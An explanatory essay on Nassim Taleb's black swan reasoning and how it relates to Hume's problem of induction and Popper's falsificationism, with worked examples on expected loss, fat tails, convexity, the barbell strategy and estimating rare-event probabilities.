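# Black Swan Reasoning and the Cost of Being Wrong: What It Adds to Hume and Popper

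## What did Hume and Popper ask about generalizations, and what does Taleb ask instead?

Black swan reasoning is an approach to decisions under uncertainty that Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former Wall Street options trader, popularized in *The Black Swan* (2007). Its advice is to look first at the harm a mistaken belief would do, and to give much less weight to how likely the belief is to be true. The name comes from a stock example in logic. Europeans had seen only white swans and assumed that all swans were white, until travellers found black ones in Australia. Taleb uses the term for an event that nothing in past experience convincingly pointed to, that has an extreme effect, and that people afterwards explain in ways that make it look predictable. His examples include the war of 1914 and the stock market crash of October 1987. The discovery of black swans in Australia does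 not meet this definition because it had no great effect on anyone, as a later version of the book's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, notes in a parenthesis.

Taleb starts from two older discussions. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, asked whether observed cases can ever justify a generalization, a claim about all cases of a kind or about future cases. Karl Popper, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, replied that observation can refute a generalization but never establish it.

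### The turkey and Hume's argument

A farmer feeds a turkey every morning for 1,000 days, and the turkey concludes that he always will. On day 1,001, shortly before Thanksgiving, the farmer kills it. Bertrand Russell told this story about a chicken in *The Problems of Philosophy*, and Taleb changed it to a turkey at Thanksgiving. Taleb points out that the turkey feels safest on the evening of day 1,000, when it has the most evidence that the feeding will continue but is about to be killed. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after an unbroken run of *n* successes as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 1,000 feedings, the estimated chance that the farmer will feed the turkey the next morning is 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9 percent.

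The turkey expects the next morning to be like the ones it has seen. Hume asked what justifies this kind of inference in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He did not call it "induction", as Princeton University's *The Problem of Induction* notes. Students usually meet his argument in the following reconstruction.

1. Every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that nature is uniform, meaning that the future will resemble the past in the relevant respects.
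2. This assumption is not a truth of logic. Anyone can describe, without contradicting himself, a world in which the feeding stops tomorrow or bread ceases to nourish. So pure reasoning cannot prove the assumption.
3. Experience remains. One might argue that nature has always been uniform so far and will therefore stay uniform. But that is itself an inference from past to future, and it relies on the assumption it was supposed to support.
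4. Hence no non-circular argument shows that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones.

This is the problem of induction. Skillful Reasoning's *Hume's Problem of Induction* uses much the same steps to conclude that inductive inferences have no justification at all. Russell wrote that without a solution "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*). Philosophers have tried to find a proof of uniformity that step 2 overlooks, or to show that the circularity in step 3 is harmless. Others have accepted a weaker standard of justification, and some have accepted that the doubt remains.

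The turkey is a vivid but imperfect illustration of the problem of induction, because its mistake was to pick the wrong regularity. Russell, in *Principle of induction*, defines belief in the uniformity of nature as the belief that everything that happens falls under some general law without exceptions. Nothing on day 1,001 broke such a law, since farmers raise turkeys to kill them. Taleb stresses the difference between the turkey and the butcher, who knew what was coming, because on his account an event is a black swan only relative to someone's expectations. The turkey could in principle have avoided its surprise by learning more about farms. More knowledge would not solve Hume's problem. The butcher's confidence that his knife will cut tomorrow rests on the same unproved assumption as the turkey's confidence that it will be fed, and learning more about knives only adds to the stock of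 past cases. Taleb nevertheless often uses "the turkey problem" and "the problem of induction" interchangeably, which makes him needlessly hard to follow.

Taleb does not credit Hume with discovering the problem of induction. He says that Sextus Empiricus, a Greek medical writer of about the second century, had already stated it precisely, that the eleventh-century theologian al-Ghazali used it against the philosophers of his day, and that Hume took a good deal from the French sceptic Pierre Bayle.

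### Popper's reply

Popper accepted that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but he denied that science needs such a proof. Even after a million white swans, the next could be black, and it would then follow by deduction alone that not all swans are white. Because this deduction doesn't assume that nature is uniform, refutation avoids the circularity of confirmation. On this view, scientists should propose bold conjectures and then search for observations that would refute them. Popper would claim only that a conjecture that survives the search has not been refuted so far. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* refers to his "anathema" of induction and places it among the treatments that do without probability.

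Taleb accepts this asymmetry and likes to illustrate it with an example from medicine. A scan that finds one malignant tumour shows that the patient has cancer, but a scan that finds none gives the doctor only no evidence of disease. Taleb complains that physicians, in conversation, confuse this with evidence of no disease. He admits that refutation is somewhat less certain in practice than in theory, since a scanner may be faulty or a witness to a crime may have been drunk. Still, he holds that people can know what is wrong with much more confidence than what is right.

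This does little to help the turkey. On day 1,000, its generalization is a conjecture that has passed every test. On day 1,001, the farmer refutes it by killing the turkey, which then cannot propose a better one.

### Taleb's change of question

In *Nassim Nicholas Taleb*, Sandis's 2008 interview for *Philosophy Now*, Taleb explains why he asks about consequences instead. He says that people do not act on their degrees of belief. Someone may be 99 percent certain that a plant is not poisonous and still refuse to eat it, yet accept a bet that he thinks he has a 0.1 percent chance of winning. The perception of consequences, Taleb concludes, "is everything in decision-making – not likelihood of truth".

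"Everything" is too strong, as Taleb's own examples show. Refusing to eat the plant makes sense because a 1 percent chance of poisoning is too great a risk to take for a salad. If the chance were one in a trillion, a sensible person would eat it. The plant and the bet show that likelihood alone does not settle what to do, because two beliefs held with equal confidence can call for opposite actions when the consequences differ. Likelihood still matters, though, because the expected gain or loss depends on both the probability of each outcome and its size. Taleb also sets probability aside because he thinks nobody can work it out for rare events, while their possible impact is much easier to judge, but that is a separate claim that needs its own argument.

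Taleb makes the claim in the book's thirteenth chapter, on what to do if one cannot predict. He writes that focusing on the consequences, "which you can know", rather than on the probability, "which you can't know", is "the central idea of uncertainty". (He also gives the central idea of the book as our blindness to large deviations in the prologue, and as asymmetric outcomes earlier in the thirteenth chapter.) He applies the focus on consequences to a portfolio that a market crash would ruin. He cannot compute the odds of a crash, but he can buy insurance or move the money he is unwilling to lose into safer investments. In the same chapter, he tells readers to rank their beliefs by the harm they may do rather than by their plausibility. He accepts forecasting the weather for a picnic, where an error means a wet afternoon, but warns against basing anything that matters on a government forecast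 of social security for 2040.

Taleb sees this as a reversal of Hume, who, he says, was a radical sceptic in his study but dropped the matter when he went out. Taleb wants to be sceptical precisely where people have something to lose in daily life. Sandis objected that Hume also recommended a "mitigated" scepticism, which Hume thought durable and useful outside the study. The passages Sandis cites support him, so the contrast is less sharp than Taleb makes it. The two men do differ in what they doubt. In a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb warns against confusing his problem, which is the role exceptional events play once they occur, with the logical problem philosophers raise about the possibility of an exception. Elsewhere in the same book he contradicts the footnote by calling the problem of induction "the technical name for the Black Swan". The footnote is the better guide,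 because the advice about portfolios and picnics would stand even if someone solved Hume's problem.

### Truth, justification and exposure

Hume asked whether we are justified in believing a generalization. Popper asked whether the generalization is true, and his method is a way to find out when it is false. Taleb asks what would happen to someone relying on it if it failed.

The turkey story can be extended with a neighbour who watches over the farmer's fence each morning, knows nothing about Thanksgiving, and forms the same belief as the turkey from the same 1,000 observations. The generalization is false for both of them, and the neighbour has whatever justification the turkey has. On day 1,001 the turkey is killed, while the neighbour is mildly surprised. The turkey differs from the butcher in knowledge and from the neighbour in exposure, which is what a particular person or institution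 gains or loses depending on what happens. Exposure varies with an observer's situation, whereas truth is the same for every observer and justification varies only with their evidence and how they reason from it.

It also appeals to a trader because people can often change it without learning anything. A homeowner who buys fire insurance knows no more about the chance of a fire than he did the day before, and the house is just as likely to burn, but he would lose less money if it did. Taleb's turkey, unlike his readers, has no way to limit its loss like this.

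### Body weight and wealth

How much harm a failed generalization can do depends partly on the kind of quantity it describes. Taleb asks the reader to picture a thousand randomly chosen people in a stadium, then add the heaviest person they can think of, someone three times the average weight. That person makes up 3 parts in 1,003 of the total weight, or about 0.3 percent (Taleb says roughly half a percent, which is also small). With ten thousand people in the stadium, that share would be about a tenth as large.

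If the newcomer is Bill Gates, with the $80 billion that Taleb assumes for him, the crowd's total wealth jumps by a factor of 1,000, according to a sidebar to the interview with Sandis. That figure is right if the other thousand people own about $80,000 each. Gates then holds 99.9 percent of the wealth in the stadium. Taleb calculates that one person would have to weigh fifty million pounds to account for a comparable share of the crowd's weight.

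Statisticians call the far ends of a distribution its tails. Body weight is thin-tailed because no single person dominates the total weight of a large group. Wealth is fat-tailed because one person's fortune can dominate the group's total. Taleb calls the two domains Mediocristan and Extremistan. He puts height and calorie consumption in Mediocristan (a person eats close to 800,000 calories a year, and no one day's dinner makes much difference to that). In Extremistan he puts book sales, the populations of cities, deaths in war, earthquake damage and financial markets. Not every extreme event in Extremistan is a black swan, because some are rare but familiar, and people who study them know roughly what to expect. Mediocristan is not always safe either, since a person can be badly surprised by a thin-tailed quantity if he has forgotten that it varies.

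The distinction affects how much we can learn from a sample as well as how much we can lose. A Martian could estimate the average height of human beings by measuring a hundred of them. A sample of a hundred would tell him little about their average wealth, because the figure depends heavily on whether the sample includes a billionaire. Most samples of that size don't, and nothing in them looks extreme. In the interview, Taleb says we can mistake Extremistan for Mediocristan until the extreme case arrives, but never the reverse.

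Taleb's example of an expensive error is that of large American banks, which had made steady profits for a long time and thought of themselves as conservative. In the summer of 1982 their borrowers in South and Central America defaulted together, and by Taleb's account the banks lost close to everything they had ever earned. A thousand days of small changes in a man's weight put a fairly firm limit on what he can weigh on day 1,001, but a bank's record of small gains on its loans over the same period puts no comparable limit on what it can lose.

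## How can the cost of an error matter more than the chance of it?

A person can be right to refuse to act on a belief he is almost sure of, and a little arithmetic shows when. Suppose he gains *b* by acting on the belief if it is right, loses *L* if it is wrong, and neither gains nor loses by doing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the belief is wrong, his average gain over many such cases is

(1 − *p*)*b* − *pL*.

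This is above zero only if

*p* < *b*/(*b* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability, the chance of error at which his expected gain and expected loss are equal. If he stands to gain and lose the same amount, it is one half, and he need only think the belief more likely true than false. If he would lose 99 times what he would gain, it is 1 in 100. Once the loss is much larger than the gain, doubling the loss roughly halves the chance of error he can accept. (Ranking actions by their average gain is the simplest form of expected utility theory, which is far older than Taleb.)

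Taleb's example of a plant that someone is 99 percent sure is not poisonous is an easy case. Suppose eating it in a salad is worth 1 and being poisoned is a loss of 10,000. The expected value of eating it is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10,000, or about −99. The break-even probability of poisoning is 1 in 10,001, so the eater would have to be more than 99.99 percent sure the plant was safe for the salad to be worth eating. The figure of 10,000 is invented, but at a 1 percent risk, any loss more than 99 times the value of the salad is enough to make refusal right.

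The bet with a 0.1 percent chance of winning, by contrast, is worth taking, although the bettor will almost certainly lose his stake. If the stake is 1 and a win brings 2,000, the expected value is 0.001 × 2,000 − 0.999 × 1, or about +1. His chance of being wrong is 99.9 percent, just below the break-even probability, which is now 2,000/2,001, or about 99.95 percent.

The bettor has much less room for mistakes about the odds than the eater. If the plant were a tenth as likely to be poisonous as the eater thinks, he should still leave it alone. If the bettor's chance of winning were half what he thinks, the bet would be worth about nothing. So a rough estimate of the probability is good enough only when the probability is far from the break-even point. This claim is easier to defend than Taleb's remark to Sandis that the likelihood of truth does not matter in decisions.

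In *The Fourth Quadrant*, an essay for the website Edge, Taleb (2008) observes that people need evidence of safety before they take a risk. They can refuse to drink water without evidence that it is poisonous, and refuse Russian roulette without evidence that the gun is loaded. The break-even probability explains why the burden of proof falls on showing safety, and when that burden shifts. A man dying of thirst gains a great deal from the water, so he should accept a risk of poisoning that would be foolish for someone with a tap at home.

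Errors in estimating the chance of a loss and its size also multiply. In Fortune's *What's next for nuclear power* (2011), published during Japan's nuclear crisis, Taleb says people tend to underestimate both the probability of rare events and the damage they do. An operator who estimates each at a third of its true value expects only a ninth of the true average loss.

### Right 1,000 times in 1,001

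The same arithmetic applies to a trader, who, unlike the turkey, can change his exposure. He sells insurance against a market crash and earns 1 a day for 1,000 quiet days. On day 1,001 the market crashes and he loses 5,000. He ends at −4,000, even though he was right on 1,000 of 1,001 days that the market would not crash that day. To break even, he needed the daily chance of a crash to be 1 in 5,001. A crash once in 1,001 days is about five times as frequent, so his business loses money.

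Now suppose he pays 0.2 a day to a larger insurer that covers everything beyond the first 500 of his loss. He keeps 0.8 a day, so he has 800 when the crash comes, loses 500 and ends at +300. Crashes are as likely as before, but his break-even probability has risen to 1 in 626, so he now makes money on average with one crash in 1,001 days.

Both results depend on when the crash comes, so frequency has not dropped out of the calculation.

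| Day of the crash | Final result without the cap | Final result with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | −4,900 | −420 |
| 1,001 | −4,000 | +300 |
| 10,001 | +5,000 | +7,500 |
| 30,001 | +25,000 | +23,500 |

The seller needs 5,000 quiet days to break even without the cap and 625 with it. After 22,500 quiet days, or about 62 years, he has paid more for the cap than it will save him. He would need a very long record to know which row of the table he is in, and people often rely on a short one. A friend of Taleb's borrowed money to buy a package of subprime loans, on the argument that thirty years of history showed the trade to be safe.

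The cap in this example is suspiciously cheap. The larger insurer collects 200 and pays out 4,500, so it is now in the turkey's position. If its managers knew that crashes come about once in 1,000 days, they would charge about 4.5 a day. That is more than the seller's entire income, so he would do better to close the business. Insurance moves a loss from the buyer to the insurer, and the buyer comes out ahead on average only if the insurer has underpriced it. A buyer may still sensibly pay a fair price if the full loss would ruin him. Selling a tenth as many policies would not make the seller's business profitable on average either, because his gain and his loss would shrink together and the break-even probability would stay at 1 in 5,001. He would end at −400, which he might survive.

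It also matters who bears the loss. Suppose the seller works for a bank that pays him a tenth of its daily profit as a bonus and never asks for it back. He has collected 100 by the time of the crash, and the bank ends at −4,100. Taleb (2010), in *Why Did The Crisis of 2008 Happen?*, partly blames the crisis on such contracts. He argues that a manager on an annual bonus does best by postponing losses rather than by making profits, and can postpone them by taking bets with a high chance of a small gain and a small chance of a very large loss. Such a manager may know that the crash will come and still be right, from his own point of view, to keep selling.

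### The four quadrants

The seller went wrong by treating a question about size as a yes-or-no question. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb classifies decisions with this mistake in mind. In some decisions, only the truth of a statement matters. A bet on a football match pays the same whether the team wins by one goal or six, and a woman is either pregnant or not. In others, the payoff depends on how large the event is. An investor, for example, cares how much he makes or loses as well as how often. Taleb then divides both kinds of decision by whether the quantities involved are thin-tailed or fat-tailed.

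| | Thin-tailed (Mediocristan) | Fat-tailed (Extremistan) |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes-or-no payoff** | First quadrant: statistics work very well | Second quadrant: well-studied problems, but few real decisions |
| **Payoff depends on size** | Third quadrant: statistics work surprisingly well | Fourth quadrant: do not rely on statistics |

The fourth quadrant is dangerous because a large event there has no typical size. Taleb compares human lifespans with market losses. A newborn girl in a rich country can expect to live to about 79. A woman of 79 can expect another 10 years, and a woman of 90 another 4.7, so the expected remaining years shrink with age. With financial losses, the average excess over a threshold grows as the threshold rises. By his figures, losses worse than 5 units average about 8, losses worse than 50 average about 80, and losses worse than 100 average 250. Someone who correctly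 predicts a loss of "more than 50" therefore still knows rather little about how much money to set aside.

A yes-or-no bet removes this difficulty even when the underlying quantity can take extreme values. Taleb, in *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, proves that such bets are always thin-tailed. The bet pays one of two fixed amounts, so no single result can dominate the total of a long series, whatever the distribution of the event behind it. He adds that a few observers in the early twentieth century saw that the great powers might go to war, but virtually nobody foresaw a war that would kill twenty million. A bet on whether war would break out would have paid those few observers regardless of how many people it killed.

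His best example of the confusion is the American bank Morgan Stanley, which correctly predicted the subprime crisis but had the wrong exposure to it. The bank arranged its positions to profit from a moderate fall in the market. The market fell much further, and beyond a certain point those positions lost money, so the bank lost billions.

Taleb also quantifies the difference between the two kinds of payoff. He uses a Pareto distribution, a standard model of fat-tailed quantities, whose tail exponent determines how fast large values become rare. A lower exponent means a fatter tail. He lowers the exponent until the chance of passing a certain threshold rises from 2 to 4 percent. This doubles the value of a yes-or-no bet on the threshold, but a payoff equal to the quantity whenever it passes the threshold becomes about 37 times as valuable.

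The calculation is correct, but Taleb starts it from an exponent of about 1.2 and ends at 1.01, close to 1, where the average becomes infinite. In *The Fourth Quadrant* he reports that researchers usually find average exponents between 2 and 3 for economic data. Starting from 2.5, the same doubling of the probability multiplies the open-ended payoff by only about 2.3. Taleb would answer that estimates of the exponent are very unreliable, and that the true value may be lower than 2.5 even when the estimate is 2.5. That is a fair reply, but it means the figure of 37 is a warning about a bad case and doesn't describe the ordinary one.

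Bankers can make the confusion worse with a popular measure called Value at Risk. In an example from Taleb's paper on the crisis, a daily Value at Risk of $1 million at 1 percent means that the chance of losing $1 million or more on a given day is below 1 percent, but the loss on such a day could be $5 million. The insurance seller would look even better, because he loses money on only one day in 1,001, so his managers would see no loss at the 1 percent level.

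For decisions in the fourth quadrant, Taleb advises changing the exposure instead of trying to improve the forecast. He calls this "clipping tails", which means cutting off the largest losses so that the decision moves into the third quadrant, where ordinary statistics work. The seller did this by buying his cap. Spare capacity can also limit losses, without a contract. On one day in August 2007, the investment bank Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its average daily volume of transactions, and Taleb asks whether 29 times would have broken the system. He compares redundancy to an option that must be bought, because a firm with idle cash or unused computers earns less in every ordinary year than a rival without them.

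### Curvature

Capping large losses is easy to recommend when a contract states how large they can be. Often no contract does, and people learn how bad a bad case is only when they are in it. Taleb suggests looking at how quickly harm grows as the shock gets larger. *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles* (Taleb, 2012) retells a rabbinical story about a king who swore in anger to crush his son with a great stone. An adviser had the stone broken into pebbles so that the king could pelt his son with them, keeping the oath without killing him. The total weight was the same, but the harm was much smaller because a ten-pound stone does more than ten times the damage of a one-pound stone.

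Taleb argues that anything fragile that still exists must be harmed disproportionately by large shocks. A coffee cup takes countless tiny knocks for every hard one. If each knock did damage in proportion to its force, the tiny ones would have broken the cup long ago. So fragile things that have survived must be nearly immune to small shocks, and the remaining danger is from large ones. The argument is convincing for cups but weaker for things that repair themselves or that people maintain, since these could survive steady proportional damage.

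Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, turn the idea into a definition. They pick a breaking point *K* on the bad side of a quantity whose centre is Ω, and measure the expected shortfall beyond it,

ξ = ∫ (Ω − *x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all *x* below *K*,

where *f* is the probability density of *x*. Fragility is the rate at which ξ grows when the quantity becomes more variable on its bad side. They then prove that fragility can come from the shape of the exposure. If an outcome depends on some outside quantity through a curve that bends downward in the bad region and is straight elsewhere, the outcome is more fragile than the quantity itself, provided that the breaking point lies far enough out. (For a normal distribution this means more than about 1.6 standard deviations below the centre.)

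Taleb and Douady propose a test that does not require computing the integral. It compares the outcome at some level *x* with the average of the outcomes at *x* + *d* and *x* − *d*. If the average is worse, the payoff is concave and variation does harm. If the average is better, the payoff is convex and variation helps. If they are equal, the payoff is a straight line between those points and variation makes no difference on average.

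Road traffic is Taleb's everyday example. Suppose a drive to the airport takes 50 minutes when 90,000 cars are on the road, 60 minutes with 100,000 and 90 minutes with 110,000. A traveller who meets 90,000 cars one day and 110,000 the next spends an average of 70 minutes a day in the car, 10 more than one who meets 100,000 on both days, although the average number of cars is the same. A planner who knew the exact average traffic but not how much it varied would predict 60 minutes and underestimate the average drive by 10.

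The last two journey times follow Taleb's rough figure that 10 percent more cars can add 50 percent to the journey, and he calls his own graph of the effect very hypothetical. There is better support for the general pattern that travel time rises faster and faster as traffic grows. Sun (2024), in a study of the fragility of road networks, cites a formula with this pattern that the U.S. Bureau of Public Roads published in 1964. In the formula's usual version, the delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, so 10 percent more cars can never add more than about 46 percent to the journey, which suggests that Taleb's figure is somewhat high.

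Taleb and Douady apply the test to public finance with invented numbers. A government expects unemployment of 9 percent and therefore a deficit of 200 billion. At 8 percent the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10 percent it would be 550 billion. If unemployment is equally likely to be 8 or 10 percent, the expected deficit is 312.5 billion. Even if its economists' forecast of average unemployment was exactly right, they underestimated the deficit by 112.5 billion because they treated an uncertain number as fixed.

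The authors recommend the same test for banks. A regulator who asks what a bank would lose if the stock market fell 15 percent should also ask about falls of 10 and 20 percent. If the loss grows more between 15 and 20 percent than between 10 and 15, losses are accelerating, and the bank probably has a larger hidden loss that would appear in a steeper fall. They cite Dexia, which got into distress a few days after passing a stress test. They also compare the method to measuring a child with a faulty ruler, which gives the wrong height but still shows whether the child is growing.

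The test can miss the insurance seller's hidden loss if the falls it tries are too small. Suppose he pays out only if the market falls by more than 25 percent. He then earns 1 whether it falls by 10, 15 or 20 percent, and the regulator's three numbers lie on a straight line. To find the danger, the regulator has to choose a *d* large enough to reach the bend, so he needs some idea of where the bend is. Taleb and Douady also advise trying falls of 25 and 30 percent, which helps here but would miss a policy that paid out only at 40. They call Value at Risk "totally ineffective, no need for further discussion", yet their own test can miss the same hidden loss.

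They also describe the test as free of probabilities. Its three numbers are, but the decision that follows depends on how often the traffic swings. The traveller loses 10 minutes a day only if the traffic swings by 10,000 cars every day. If it swings on only two days a year, he can ignore the effect, even though the curve is just as bent.

When harm grows faster than the size of an exposure, splitting one large exposure into several small ones reduces the harm. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up an enormous hidden position. By Taleb's account, the bank rushed to sell close to $70 billion of stocks and lost nearly $6 billion in the sale alone. He claims that a $7 billion sale would have cost the bank nothing, because it would hardly have moved prices, and that ten banks a tenth of the size, each with its own smaller fraud,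 would have lost close to nothing in total. As he says himself, this holds only if the ten frauds are discovered at different times. Ten banks that all had to sell the same stocks on the same morning would push prices down as far as one large bank did.

### Options and the barbell

Curvature can also work in a person's favour. In the talk *How Things Gain From Disorder* (STVP, 2024), Taleb says that people who hear strong winds are coming can build a wall or build windmills. For a trader, the equivalent of a windmill is an option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price.

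Suppose a share costs 100 and an option to buy it at 100 next month costs 5. If the share goes to 120, the owner of the option uses it and gains 15. If the share stays at 100 or falls to 80, he lets the option lapse and loses 5. His results at 80 and 120 average +5, compared with −5 at 100, so his payoff is convex. Someone who owns the share itself makes −20, 0 or +20 at these prices, so his payoff is a straight line. The owner of the option does not need to know which way the share will move, and he cannot lose more than 5.

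He does need the share to move. If large moves up and down are equally likely, and the share otherwise stays at 100, he gains on average only if it moves in more than half of all months. If it moves in one month out of five, he loses 3 a month on average. Option sellers also know about convexity and charge for it. An option with a favourable payoff curve is a bargain only if its price assumes less movement than actually occurs, so the buyer still has to judge how often the share will move.

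The insurance seller's customers had the same kind of payoff. Someone who pays 1 a day for protection and collects 5,000 on day 1,001 ends at +4,000, despite being wrong 1,000 times in 1,001. He looks foolish until then, and on day 1,000 his account stands at −1,000. If he starts with only 600, he runs out of money long before the crash and collects nothing. If the crash comes on day 6,001 instead, he has paid 6,000 to receive 5,000. Almost everything depends on one day, and a real portfolio can behave the same way. In Taleb's chart of a derivatives portfolio tied to British interest rates, covering 1988 to 2008, close to 99 percent of all the variation comes from the day the European Monetary System collapsed.

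Taleb's barbell strategy is a way to own such bets without going broke while waiting for them to pay off. According to a passage of *The Black Swan* quoted in the blog Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, an investor should put 85 to 90 percent of his money in the safest assets available and the rest in extremely speculative bets, such as options or stakes in many young companies. Equivalently, he can hold a speculative portfolio and insure it against losses beyond about 15 percent. He avoids medium-risk investments because he would have to trust somebody's estimate of their risk. With $100,000 split 90 to 10, the most he can lose is $10,000, however wrong he is about the bets, provided that the safe assets really are safe.

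Taleb and Douady also apply the barbell outside finance, to trial and error in which the loss from each failed trial is limited and the gain from a success has no fixed limit. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb says that a biotech company's surprises are usually good, since most of its drugs fail cheaply and one may succeed beyond all forecasts. He says a bank that lends money faces almost only bad surprises, since the most a borrower will do is repay the loan with interest.

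The barbell limits an investor's loss for only one round of bets. If his $10,000 of options expires worthless, he has $90,000 left and must buy more options to keep his chance of a large gain. If he puts a tenth of his remaining money into options every year and they all expire worthless, he has about $59,000 after five years and $35,000 after ten, ignoring interest on the safe part. For him to get back to $100,000 in the tenth year, that year's options would have to return about seventeen times their price.

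## Are consequences easier to know than probabilities?

Taleb's advice to look at consequences depends on their being easier to know than probabilities. In his interview with Sandis, he says that potential impact is "vastly easier to figure out" than probability, because samples are too small to establish the probability of a rare event. The blog Value Investing World (2012) quotes a slightly different version from *The Black Swan*: "the effect of an event on us is considerably easier to ascertain". The mathematics of small samples largely supports his claim about probability. His claim about impact is less well supported, and some of the best evidence against it comes from his own work.

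### What a clean record rules out

The insurance seller makes money on average only if the daily chance of a crash is below 1 in 5,001. Suppose he has seen 1,000 quiet days and no crash. If the daily chance of a crash is *p* and the days are independent, the chance of *n* quiet days in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. He can reject any *p* that would have made his run of quiet days very unlikely, and statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent. The largest *p* he cannot reject solves

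(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for small *p* the solution is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 quiet days, the seller can say with 95 percent confidence that the daily chance of a crash is no higher than 0.3 percent, or 1 in 333. That limit is 15 times his break-even rate of 1 in 5,001. To bring it down to the break-even rate, he needs about 15,000 quiet days, or 41 years.

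In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of endoscopic operations. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death cannot rule out a death rate of 3 percent.

For someone with a gain of *b* and a loss of *L*, the rule gives the length of clean record he needs as

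*n* > 3(1 + *L*/*b*).

The evidence required therefore grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of loss to gain. When the loss is 99 times the gain, 300 clean cases are enough. The possibly poisonous salad has a loss of 10,000, so about 30,000 people would have to eat the plant unharmed. The seller's cap reduces the number of quiet days he needs from 15,000 to about 1,900.

Taleb gives similar figures in *The Fourth Quadrant*. He says that 3,000 days of data might establish the frequency of an event that happens once in 1,000 days, and that one that happens once in 5,000 days needs 15,000 days "or more". A good estimate needs many more, because such an event happens three times on average in 15,000 days but could easily happen once or five times. An estimate with a typical error of 10 percent would take about 100 crashes, and the seller would have to wait nearly 1,400 years for them.

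All of this assumes that the seller's days are independent and that the probability of a crash is constant, which O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, lists as requirements for the rule of three. Markets meet neither requirement. Suppose that market conditions last about 250 days at a time and that a crash depends mostly on those conditions. The seller's 1,000 quiet days then amount to four independent trials, and he can rule out only that crashes occur in more than about 53 percent of such periods.

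He may also be looking at a biased set of records. Taleb's 2011 testimony to a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, enclosed a paper pointing out that catastrophes tend to be missing from the data on anything that has to survive them. If 1,000 sellers in separate markets each face a crash about once in 1,001 days that would put them out of business, about 368 of them will still be trading after 1,000 days. A newcomer who studies only these firms will find no crashes in their records.

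### What the seller knew beforehand

A Bayesian statistician would object that nobody has to rely on the clean record alone. Laplace's rule, which gave the turkey its 99.9 percent, puts the chance of a crash after *n* quiet days at 1/(*n* + 2). By that rule, the seller can start selling after 5,000 quiet days instead of 15,000, because he acts on his best estimate rather than waiting for 95 percent confidence.

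Laplace's rule itself assumes that, before any observations, every crash rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Statisticians often use other starting assumptions that are meant to be just as neutral. The choice makes little difference in most problems, but Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that it makes a large difference when the event has never happened. After the seller's 1,000 quiet days, Laplace's assumption gives a crash chance of 1 in 1,002. A common alternative named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys gives 1 in 2,002, and an assumption from the same family with more weight on rates close to 0 and 1 gives 1 in 10,002. With the same evidence, the seller should stop selling under either of the first two assumptions but carry on under the third.

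Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should also use whatever else they know. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors give patients before an X-ray. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 1.5 patients per 1,000, and none of the first 167 patients to receive the new one had a reaction. The rule of three allows a risk as high as 1.8 percent. Starting from the old agent's record, Winkler and colleagues estimate the next patient's risk at 0.022 percent. This is reasonable if the old drug is a good guide to the new one. The seller could likewise start from crashes in other countries and earlier decades, if he had reason to think that those markets resembled his own.

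They also show that a cautious estimate can make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-alarm rate, they put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8 percent. Their best estimate of that rate was lower and gave a chance of 5.3 percent, because a positive result is stronger evidence of the disorder when false alarms are rarer.

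### The average size of a large loss

The seller knows that a crash costs him 5,000. Most people exposed to a crash do not know how much it would cost them, so they have to estimate its size as well as its frequency. Under a Pareto distribution, also called a power law, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)ᵃ, where *m* is the smallest loss and *a* is the tail exponent. The average of all losses greater than some threshold *K* is then

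*K* + ∫ (*K*/*x*)ᵃ d*x* = *aK*/(*a* − 1), with the integral taken over all *x* above *K*.

The average loss beyond a threshold *K* is 1.5*K* for a tail exponent of 3, 2*K* for 2, 3*K* for 1.5 and 11*K* for 1.1. A bank that assumes an exponent of 3 therefore expects its losses beyond $1 billion to average $1.5 billion, but they would average $11 billion if the exponent were 1.1.

In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb reports more than 40,000 estimates of this exponent from different samples of economic data. He puts their average error at more than 1, roughly the difference between an exponent of 2 and one of 3. He adds that a smaller change can multiply the expected loss beyond a threshold by more than ten. The formula supports this. For a threshold ten times the smallest loss, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2 raises the chance of passing the threshold from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. It also raises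 the average loss beyond the threshold from 1.5*K* to 2*K*, so the expected loss becomes about 13 times as large.

However, the 40,000 estimates come from many different variables, and silver prices may really have a different exponent from the Swiss franc. Some of the spread that Taleb counts as error could be real differences between variables, so the error in any single estimate may be smaller than he suggests.

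Taleb has since become more optimistic about the exponent. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he writes that maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed losses most probable, can estimate it with low error. He recommends calculating the average loss from the exponent instead of averaging the observed losses directly. The direct average is misleading because it depends on rare cases that most samples lack. He says that under the power law behind the saying that 20 percent of people own 80 percent of the wealth, 92 percent of observations lie below the true average.

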